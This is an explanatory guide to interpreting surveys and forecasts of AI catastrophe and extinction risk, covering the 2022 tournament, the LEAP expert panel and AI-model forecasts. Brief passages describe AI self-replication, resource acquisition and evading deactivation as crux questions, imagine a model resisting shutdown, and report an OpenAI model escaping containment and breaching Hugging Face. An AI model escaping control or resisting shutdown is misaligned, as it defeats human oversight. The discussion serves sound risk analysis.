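Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed its extinction question. The researchers' own experiment can't fully resolve this objection, because every version of the question mentions extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London instead asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% gave priority to existential risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by members of the team, took this as a sign that researchers mostly aren't concerned about these risks.

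A researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 2023 respondents seem to have thought this way, since 86% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. Respondents to the 2023 and London surveys also had similar general attitudes to AI. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the 4,260 people in the London survey thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse. AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, so it is even more exposed to non-response bias.

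The open question shows that most researchers don't think about extinction until someone brings it up. A 5% estimate from someone who rarely thinks about the subject deserves less weight than the same estimate from someone who has worked on it. But the London survey offers no probability to compare with a personal estimate, and the team wrote that the value of the answers lay "not in their predictive power".

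### People who came because they were worried

In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median for AI researchers in 2023.

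The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought the risk deserved attention. Few people build a career on preventing a disaster they consider very improbable, and any who did would probably not have been invited. A survey of this group was therefore bound to produce a high figure, whatever the true risk.

This doesn't show that 25% is wrong. Some of these people entered the field because they had studied the arguments and found them convincing, and they know more about the subject than most conference authors do. But the survey can't show how much of their estimate reflects what they learned and how much reflects who chose to enter the field. The teacher's brother is now at 23%. If the members of his online group think like the people at the summit, he has moved almost all the way to their median, and the survey can't show why either.

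Selection can produce even higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered, before a public event began, a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' 5%, and the mean was 50.5%. The paper lists other differences that may have contributed, including a small change of wording, answers in ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress, but it's hard to see how those could explain most of the gap.

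The 59 safety leaders also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. As with the researchers' survey, readers should compare the leaders' 25% with their own estimate for takeover, but they should expect an even looser match.

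### When a million deaths count as catastrophic

A recent Delphi study produced figures that look far more alarming. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The 272 AI experts in this one put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at more than 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered.

An outcome counts as "catastrophic" here if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The threshold for deaths is hundreds of times lower than the tournament's, and an outcome can qualify without killing anyone, for instance if AI-assisted fraud costs the world economy more than $100 billion. The experts' forecasts were also conditional on "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new measures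 against AI risks.

These numbers can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe in the stricter sense, because nobody asked the experts what share of their scenarios would kill a tenth of humanity. Adding up the 18 risks would also be a mistake, since one event could count under several of them. The study is useful for learning which kinds of harm experts expect soon, but it can't serve as an external anchor for any line of the note.

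### What to do with a new survey

When a new survey appears in the news, a reader can check it in this order:

1. Find the questionnaire and copy out the exact question, with its deadline and any conditions. If it isn't public, leave the figure alone.
2. Answer that question yourself before looking at the result, unless a line in the note already matches it.
3. Look up how many people got an invitation and how many answered this particular question. For the general question in 2023 the second number is 1,321, not 2,778.
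4. Ask whether a person with the opposite opinion would have been on the list, and would have bothered to reply. If not, treat the result as a description of that group only.
5. Write down the median, the mean, and the share of answers above some round number such as 10%. Compare your estimate with the median, even if another figure suits you better.
6. See whether the researchers tried other wordings. If they tried only one, ignore any difference between your estimate and theirs that is smaller than a factor of two, since rewording the 2023 question was enough to double its median.
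7. Treat a difference from an earlier survey as a change of opinion only if the question and the way of choosing people were the same.

The 2023 results can show the teacher that 4% is an ordinary figure among AI researchers, and that 10% was too. But they can't help her decide whether the articles she read over the winter justified moving from one to the other, because the researchers answered three years before she read them.

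## Reading the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up

The AI researchers in the 2023 survey answered alone, and nobody challenged their answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and domain experts debated each other for four months and could be paid for good arguments, but their estimates ended about as far apart as they started. The often-repeated claim that the two groups differ on AI by a factor of five to ten comes largely from this tournament.

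### Who took part

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. Some summaries swap the 89 and the 80, as Hadshar does at the start of the post. But a table further down shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 took part.

Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. The others included think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general and people with a background in synthetic biology. The "AI expert" medians therefore come from 30 people for catastrophe and 29 for extinction, so recruiting a few different people could have shifted them noticeably.

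Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in teams that mixed the two. In the fourth and last stage, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers gave prizes for written reasoning that helped other people forecast more accurately.

On AI, the teams argued mainly about whether advanced enough systems would arrive in time, and whether they would have a plausible way to kill nearly everyone. Skeptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once.

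### How to pay for a forecast about 2100

Tournaments normally pay people for being right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this suits existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For questions with deadlines after 2030, the organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which works like this:

1. Each forecaster gives her own probability for the event.
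2. She also predicts what the other superforecasters and the other experts will say.
3. Once everybody has answered, the organisers compare her predictions with the groups' actual forecasts.
4. The closer her predictions are, the higher her score.

Suppose two invented forecasters, Priya and Tom, predict the median estimates of the experts and the superforecasters, which turn out to be 12% and 2%. Priya, whose own estimate is 1%, predicts 10% and 3%, so she misses by two points and one point. Tom, whose own estimate is 15%, predicts 14% and 9%, so he misses by two points and seven points. Priya gets the higher score under any sensible formula. Her own estimate doesn't directly affect her score, so she would have scored just as well with the same predictions if she privately believed 30%.

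Reciprocal scoring can still encourage accuracy. If the other forecasters are working from the same evidence and trying to get the answer right, a good way to predict their forecasts is to work out the answer carefully yourself. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also forecast short-range events more accurately, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts over decades.

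Reciprocal scoring has the weakness that it favours conventional answers, since a forecaster can score very well by correctly predicting a mistake everyone else is making. Suppose Tom has noticed a real danger that the others have missed. He should raise his own estimate, but not his prediction of theirs. His discovery won't improve his score unless he persuades them, and the prizes for reasoning help with that.

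Forecasters with the highest reciprocal scores gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) had median estimates of 1.82% for AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.088% for extinction. The top fifth of AI experts had medians of 3% and 0.24%, compared with 12% and 3% for AI experts as a whole. If a high reciprocal score indicates good judgement, the experts' 12% is probably too high.

This is weak evidence, since the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with one another at length, so they may just know each other's views.

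Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think roughly as they do. An expert who assumes this and puts the risk at 15% will badly overestimate the superforecasters' median, while someone at 2% will get it right by luck. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other participants' long-range forecasts. That mistake is weak evidence about whether they also misjudged AI.

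### The medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100

| By the end of | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Ratio | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

"A factor of five to ten" fairly describes the gap in the bottom row, but the gap is mostly much wider for earlier deadlines. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and the median AI expert put it at one in 5,000.

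The figures for 2100 are therefore a poor comparison for an estimate with a short deadline. If the teacher's 4% means a catastrophe within ten years, the nearest rows are 2030 and 2050. Her figure is close to the experts' 5% for 2050, but her deadline comes 14 years sooner, so she is probably more worried than the typical AI expert in the tournament was. Comparing her 4% with the figure for 2100 would have made her look much less worried than the experts.

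The superforecasters took AI risk seriously despite their low estimates. They considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among efforts to reduce existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, so anyone who cites the superforecasters as a reason to stop thinking about AI risk is drawing a conclusion that they didn't draw.

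### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. In the journal version, Karger and Rosenberg's team likewise write that neither side "materially moved the other's views".

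They find this less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would ever show them to be wrong, than if participants were ideal reasoners weighing weak evidence about a distant future. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones.

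That is close to motivated drift, and it would worry anyone with a private estimate, since holding a p(doom) carries almost no risk of embarrassment. But the evidence is weak, because a person who honestly expects the danger to arrive in the 2040s would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Superforecasters also had just as little risk of being embarrassed by a question about 2100, so the same mechanism could have kept their estimates low.

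### Eight weeks with 22 people

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two groups had never properly engaged with each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with the adversarial collaboration, whose two camps ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so those figures don't describe experts and superforecasters in general. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the 11 sceptics all came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and argued their case well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other side, the organisers wanted 11 people likely to say more than 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and paid for this project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and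 generalists who knew about AI. Several of these people had strong forecasting records.

The ratio of 167 between the groups is partly a result of the recruiting, so it is not a reliable measure of the gap between the two professions. The tournament's ratios of six and eight are better measures of that gap.

The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk and arranged for them to question specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

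| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap between the medians shrank by about 8%, from 5.81 to 5.34. Even that overstates the debate's effect. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. They would presumably have learned this without joining a study. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

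Estimates varied within both groups. By the end, the least worried of the concerned participants (2.4%) was much closer to the most worried sceptic (2%) than to the concerned median.

### Questions that will have answers by 2030

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for these questions. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030, and asked everyone how likely each event was and what they would believe about existential catastrophe if the event happened.

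The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The forecasts of two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael, show how the calculation works. Blake, a sceptic, put existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%, so they started 22.7 percentage points apart. If the answer is yes, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it is no, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or a little under 22 points. By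 the study's own measure, which uses logarithms, the reduction is about 5%.

Other questions did less, and some would push the camps further apart.

| If people learned whether... | Disagreement in the median pair would |
|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds these dangerous abilities by 2030 | shrink by about 5% |
| An AI-controlled robot can assemble a complicated model car by 2030 | shrink by about 3% |
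| Two major powers fight a declared war lasting at least a year by 2030 | shrink by about 2% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | grow by about 5% |
| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates by 2030 | grow by about 10% |

These percentages can't be added together, because the events are related and the researchers didn't ask about combinations. With so few participants, most of the ranking could have come out differently by chance. The METR question was one of the few that stayed near the top when the researchers accounted for this.

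A large effect was unlikely because the sceptics' estimates were so low that no single question could be expected to move them far. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later believing 1% or more, since otherwise her estimate should already be higher. Most of the convergence on the METR question comes from concerned participants who would lower their estimates if AI had not developed the abilities they feared by 2030.

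Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Learning whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, or whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release, wouldn't have changed the median estimate in either camp.

### More talk would probably not have closed the gap

The tournament had problems with engagement. In the comments under the institute's announcement, one reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A participant recalls being in a team of about a dozen people, most of them anonymous, and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details were no longer fresh in their mind. Another had never seen a comment thread lead to a conversation in which both people change their minds.

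The collaboration removed most of these obstacles, yet participants still barely changed their estimates. Each camp also understood the other's case. When the researchers asked both camps for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics' summary of the case for concern largely matched what the concerned participants had written, and vice versa. The sceptics did leave out one notable argument from the concerned participants, that survival needs many things to go right.

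Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the engagement explanation in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because they studied only 22 people and had picked half of them for being sceptical after months of exposure to the subject. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project, one reader pointed out that failing to persuade people chosen for their disagreement is much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical camp answered that the result was still informative, because sceptics could have raised their low initial estimates by a few points after finding holes in their early thinking, but didn't.

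### The same danger at a later date

Some of the gap is about timing. Both camps in the collaboration expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

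The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Some important tasks might still need people even after AI had mastered most mental work. Robots might lag far behind, and an AI would need physical abilities to gather power in the physical world. Companies or governments might also decide not to use the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

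The two camps' thousand-year forecasts, which cover a broader set of bad outcomes and nearly agree overall, look very different period by period.

| When a bad outcome first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns needn't add up to 100%. The concerned participants expected nearly all of the risk to fall in this century, while the sceptics expected most of the risk they saw to come later.

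Those forecasts also cover milder outcomes, so the near-agreement may not extend to extinction. The median forecasts for AI deliberately wiping out humanity by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%, a 600-fold difference.

The conditional forecasts from the survey after the tournament offer another way to estimate how much of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters was about timing. If they had disagreed only about when powerful AI would arrive, their forecasts should have converged when both groups assumed it would arrive by 2070. Without that assumption, their median forecasts of extinction by 2100 were 2.20 apart in log-odds. Assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 reduced the gap by about a sixth. Assuming instead that the world economy had grown by more than 15% in a single year halved the gap, with experts giving 3% and superforecasters 1%.

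By this measure, disagreement about the arrival of powerful AI accounts for between a sixth and a half of the gap. The estimate is rough because only 23 experts answered the conditional questions, which also asked about human extinction from any cause rather than from AI alone.

### Which claim is the extraordinary one

Both camps in the collaboration agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that humanity would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought this of the claim that humans would carry on safely beside something more intelligent than themselves, given that so many large animals had died out after humans arrived.

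A participant with the alias Teshi described two ways of reasoning. A sceptic lists everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies the probabilities, while a concerned participant does the same with everything that must go right for humanity to survive. The two methods can give very different results. In an example with invented numbers, if four things must go wrong and each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If three things must go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 0.9³, or 73%, so the risk is 27%. These results are close to the two camps' medians, and all the inputs sound reasonable.

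Both calculations go wrong if the steps are connected. An AI that had already escaped human control would find the next steps easier, so the sceptic should give the later ones more than 20%. A society that had solved one safety problem might also be more likely to solve the next. A reader who has built her own estimate by multiplying can repeat the calculation for the opposite outcome. If the two resulting estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100, her list of steps was a poor guide to it.

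The conditional forecasts fit this explanation well, because agreeing on a striking fact about AI would leave most of the disagreement in place. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median concerned participant's estimate would be 25% and the median sceptic's would be 1%. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, the median estimates would be 26% and 0.5%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these forecasts. First, people may have pictured different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI might imagine a model fighting off governments that try to switch it off, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory test that only technically counts. Second, conditional forecasts can be unstable. The concerned participants estimated how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate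 incidents. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour on a nearly identical one.

Different starting assumptions are still the best-supported explanation for the part of the gap that timing doesn't explain, but this doesn't show which assumptions are better. One commenter on the institute's post asked whether the concerned participants trusted long theoretical arguments on every subject or only on this one, which might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory, because there are no past examples to cite. The study followed only one debate, so it can't answer the first commenter's question.

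It did find that people in both camps looked to their own side. Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned participants, whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their estimate at all in response to the alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. That is a reasonable way to use other people's opinions, but the teacher's brother could defend relying on his online group in the same way.

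### The people who signed up

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, and many of its members treat AI risk as a leading priority. The experts may therefore have been selected partly for their concern about AI, like the safety leaders at the 2026 summit.

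We can't tell from the published figures how large this effect was. The 42% is for all 80 experts, but if it also held for the 30 AI experts, about 13 of them had been to a meetup. If all 13 gave answers in the upper half, leaving them out would move the median from the midpoint of the 30 answers to the ninth-lowest, which could be well below 12%. But leaving them out could also remove knowledge along with bias.

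The answers on nuclear war suggest that the gap between experts and superforecasters extended beyond AI. A commenter on the announcement reports that the nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%. The superforecasters put it at 0.074%, a ratio of 7.4, which is close to the 7.9 for AI extinction. Effective altruist opinion doesn't explain the nuclear gap well, since Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, had put the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1% over about a century. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats.

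This makes it less likely that the AI experts' knowledge of AI explains the whole gap. A general outlook on how fragile the world is could explain a good part of it. So could selection, since experts who volunteer for months of debate about existential risk and stay until the end may differ from other experts. A commenter suggested giving participants personality tests and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group. Without something like that, selection remains plausible, but we don't know how much of the gap it explains. It also overlaps with the previous explanation, because people's starting assumptions may have led them to study AI risk.

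### How old these figures are

The tournament's forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the follow-up collaboration ended on 31 May 2023. Both sets of forecasts predate later developments in AI, so more recent panels give a better idea of what similar people think in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored 38 of the tournament's short-range questions, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

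A reader who copies 12% or 2.13% into her notes should write "October 2022" beside it. She can use the figures to see how far her estimate is from what two groups of careful people believed then, after months of hearing each other's reasons.

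## Reading current expert panels and AI-generated forecasts

The main recent figures also come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In May and June 2026 it asked a new and larger group of experts about an AI-caused catastrophe, using the tournament's definition. Their median for 2100 was 5%. In September the institute asked four AI models a similar question, and their median was 12.3%.

A reader who wrote down the 2022 experts' 12% would be wrong to conclude from this that experts have become less worried, or that the AI models' forecasts confirm the old number.

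### The people on the panel

The experts belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed the same people roughly once a month, and plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection of 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

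Not every LEAP panelist answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. Those who answer seem to take some care, since the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

This panel is probably less selected for worry about AI than the tournament's experts were. Most waves cover subjects such as robotics, science and the economy, so an expert could join without any interest in existential risk. But people who work on AI policy make up over a third of the experts, some of them at organisations that focus on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk, also provided some of the money. Its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the four kinds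 of expert in the first three waves, which suggests that the exact mix matters little, at least for those waves' questions, which were mostly about progress and adoption.

### Three answers for each date

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the unconditional medians.

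| AI-caused catastrophe by | 2026 experts, slow progress | 2026 experts, no condition | 2026 experts, rapid progress | AI experts in the 2022 tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12% |

The woman who wrote the note in December gave an unconditional estimate of 15% for catastrophe by 2100. That is three times the median expert's 5%, which is the right figure to compare it with because it already allows for the chance of rapid progress.

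The other columns show that even experts who assume rapid progress put the risk at only 10%. Her estimate would be higher than theirs even if she were certain that AI will overtake people by 2030, so her disagreement can't be only about speed. She must also think that powerful AI is more dangerous than they do, or harder to make safe in time.

The slow column's scenario describes AI only in 2030, so the column does not show the risk in a world without powerful AI. Systems that arrive later could still cause a catastrophe in the 2080s, which may be why the 2100 figure is 2% rather than close to zero.

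The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. The experts' median forecast for one by 2100 was 10%, so they attribute roughly half of the danger to AI. The median expert attributes two-thirds of it to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if progress is slow. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to disaster, while others thought the routes that don't involve AI were also substantial dangers. The experts therefore disagree partly about what counts as AI causing a catastrophe.

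Writing down the probability of catastrophe from any cause is a quick check on a private estimate. If the note's author puts AI catastrophe at 15% and catastrophe from any cause at 16%, she is implying that nuclear war, engineered viruses and everything else add only one percentage point. She may believe that, but more likely she has been reading only about AI.

### A share of votes is not a probability

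To use the slow and rapid columns, a reader needs to know how likely rapid progress is. The institute asked the panel about this in its first wave, but the answer circulated in a misleading form. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one.

The questionnaire actually asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Suppose one expert is sure that exactly 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, and so is certain that most will choose a different one. Another expert sees a 23% chance that AI becomes so impressive that everyone chooses the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody does. His expected share is also 23%, so both experts could write the same number despite holding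 very different beliefs.

The institute changed the wording after readers pointed this out. The average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. A panellist who chooses that scenario will mean only that it fits better than the other two, not that everything in it came true.

The 23% is a vote share, not a probability, so multiplying it by the 10% in the table doesn't give the experts' overall risk. A reader who wants to combine the columns needs her own probability of rapid progress. If she gives it 50% and, for simplicity, treats every other outcome as slow, the experts' figures imply 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%, or 6% by 2100.

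### What superforecasters think now

The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives the experts' medians for catastrophe, but neither it nor the institute's September post gives the superforecasters'. It is therefore unclear whether the superforecasters' median for the same question is still about a sixth of the experts', as it was in 2022. The superforecasters' median is the first number to look for in the full report on the wave.

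On several related questions, experts and superforecasters now agree, or superforecasters give the higher probability. The institute asked for the probability that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters also both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

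Experts and superforecasters also have similar expectations about AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, in which both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did.

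That wave also repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half.

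None of this shows that superforecasters now consider a catastrophe as likely as experts do. A technology can have an enormous impact without killing anyone, and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, against 57.5% of experts. The question about a harm event had a threshold of 50 deaths, whereas a catastrophe would kill over 800 million people. A person can think such a harm event is likely and a catastrophe almost impossible.

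The tournament allows a rough guess at superforecasters' current estimate. Disagreement about when powerful AI would arrive seemed to account for between a sixth and a half of the 2022 gap between superforecasters and experts on extinction. If that disagreement has disappeared, the same proportion held for catastrophe, and nothing else has changed, superforecasters would now put catastrophe at about 1% to 2% when experts put it at 5%. This guess depends on too many assumptions to be used as an external anchor.

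The harm question also helps readers interpret alarming headlines. Both groups thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. For experts, this implies a probability of roughly 62% × 25%, or 16%, by 2031. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) covers the Delphi study's figures of more than 10%. Those figures are more comparable to this 16% than to LEAP's 0.3%, because the Delphi study and the harm question both count $100 billion in losses.

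### From 12% to 5%

Between the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% to 5%. That is a drop of 0.95 in log-odds, close to the teacher's drop of 0.98, from 10% to 4%. She could take the similarity as reassurance that her growing optimism over the winter was reasonable.

But the 12% came from the tournament's 30 or so AI specialists, while the 5% comes from a panel of more than 300 experts that includes economists and policy researchers. Suppose that everyone who works on AI risk says 12%, everyone else says 4%, and nobody ever changes their mind. The median would still fall from 12% to 4% if the first panel were mostly people who work on AI risk and the second mostly people who don't. The real difference could have arisen in much the same way. The figures are also compatible with a rise in experts' estimates, since nobody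 knows what the LEAP experts would have said in 2022.

The same table can be read as showing that experts are calming down or that they see the danger rising faster, but it is poor evidence for either. The second reading comes from comparing the forecasts per year. The two groups gave nearly the same probability for 2030, 0.35% and 0.3%, but the first had more than eight years to go and the second about four and a half, so the newer figure is about one and a half times as high per year.

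To learn whether experts have changed their minds, researchers have to ask the same people the same question twice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that LEAP's repeated surveys may help to separate real updating from noise. The question about AI's impact is an early example. The reported shifts come from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so new recruits can't explain them. The average rose, which doesn't support the idea that experts now expect less from AI, but it doesn't show that they fear it more either.

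Over those nine months, 15% of these panellists raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. The panellists had all lived through the same AI news, so either they interpreted it in opposite ways or many of their answers were unstable. Most of this movement doesn't show in the group's average, which is one reason to use an average as the reference point rather than any single expert's changing opinion.

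### Four models, once a week

The 12.3% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a public dashboard that the institute launched in September 2026. AIRO takes the median forecast of the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. The institute reports that each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The process runs every week, so later readings differ from those at launch.

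| AI-caused catastrophe by | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AIRO, 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The last row could mislead someone leaning towards alarm, because the June and September estimates come from different forecasters. The rise from 5% to 12.3% is 0.98 in log-odds. The teacher's brother, whose own estimate rose by 0.99 over the winter, might make the same mistake as his sister and say that the risk more than doubled in a summer.

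Some of the difference may still be due to news. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions that in July an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The LEAP experts had finished answering by then, and the models forecast afterwards. Nobody has asked the experts again, so we can't tell how much this mattered.

The median also rests on very few forecasts. At launch there were four models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, all built by OpenAI or Anthropic. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of 6% is the average of the middle two forecasts, so both of those must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was far below them.

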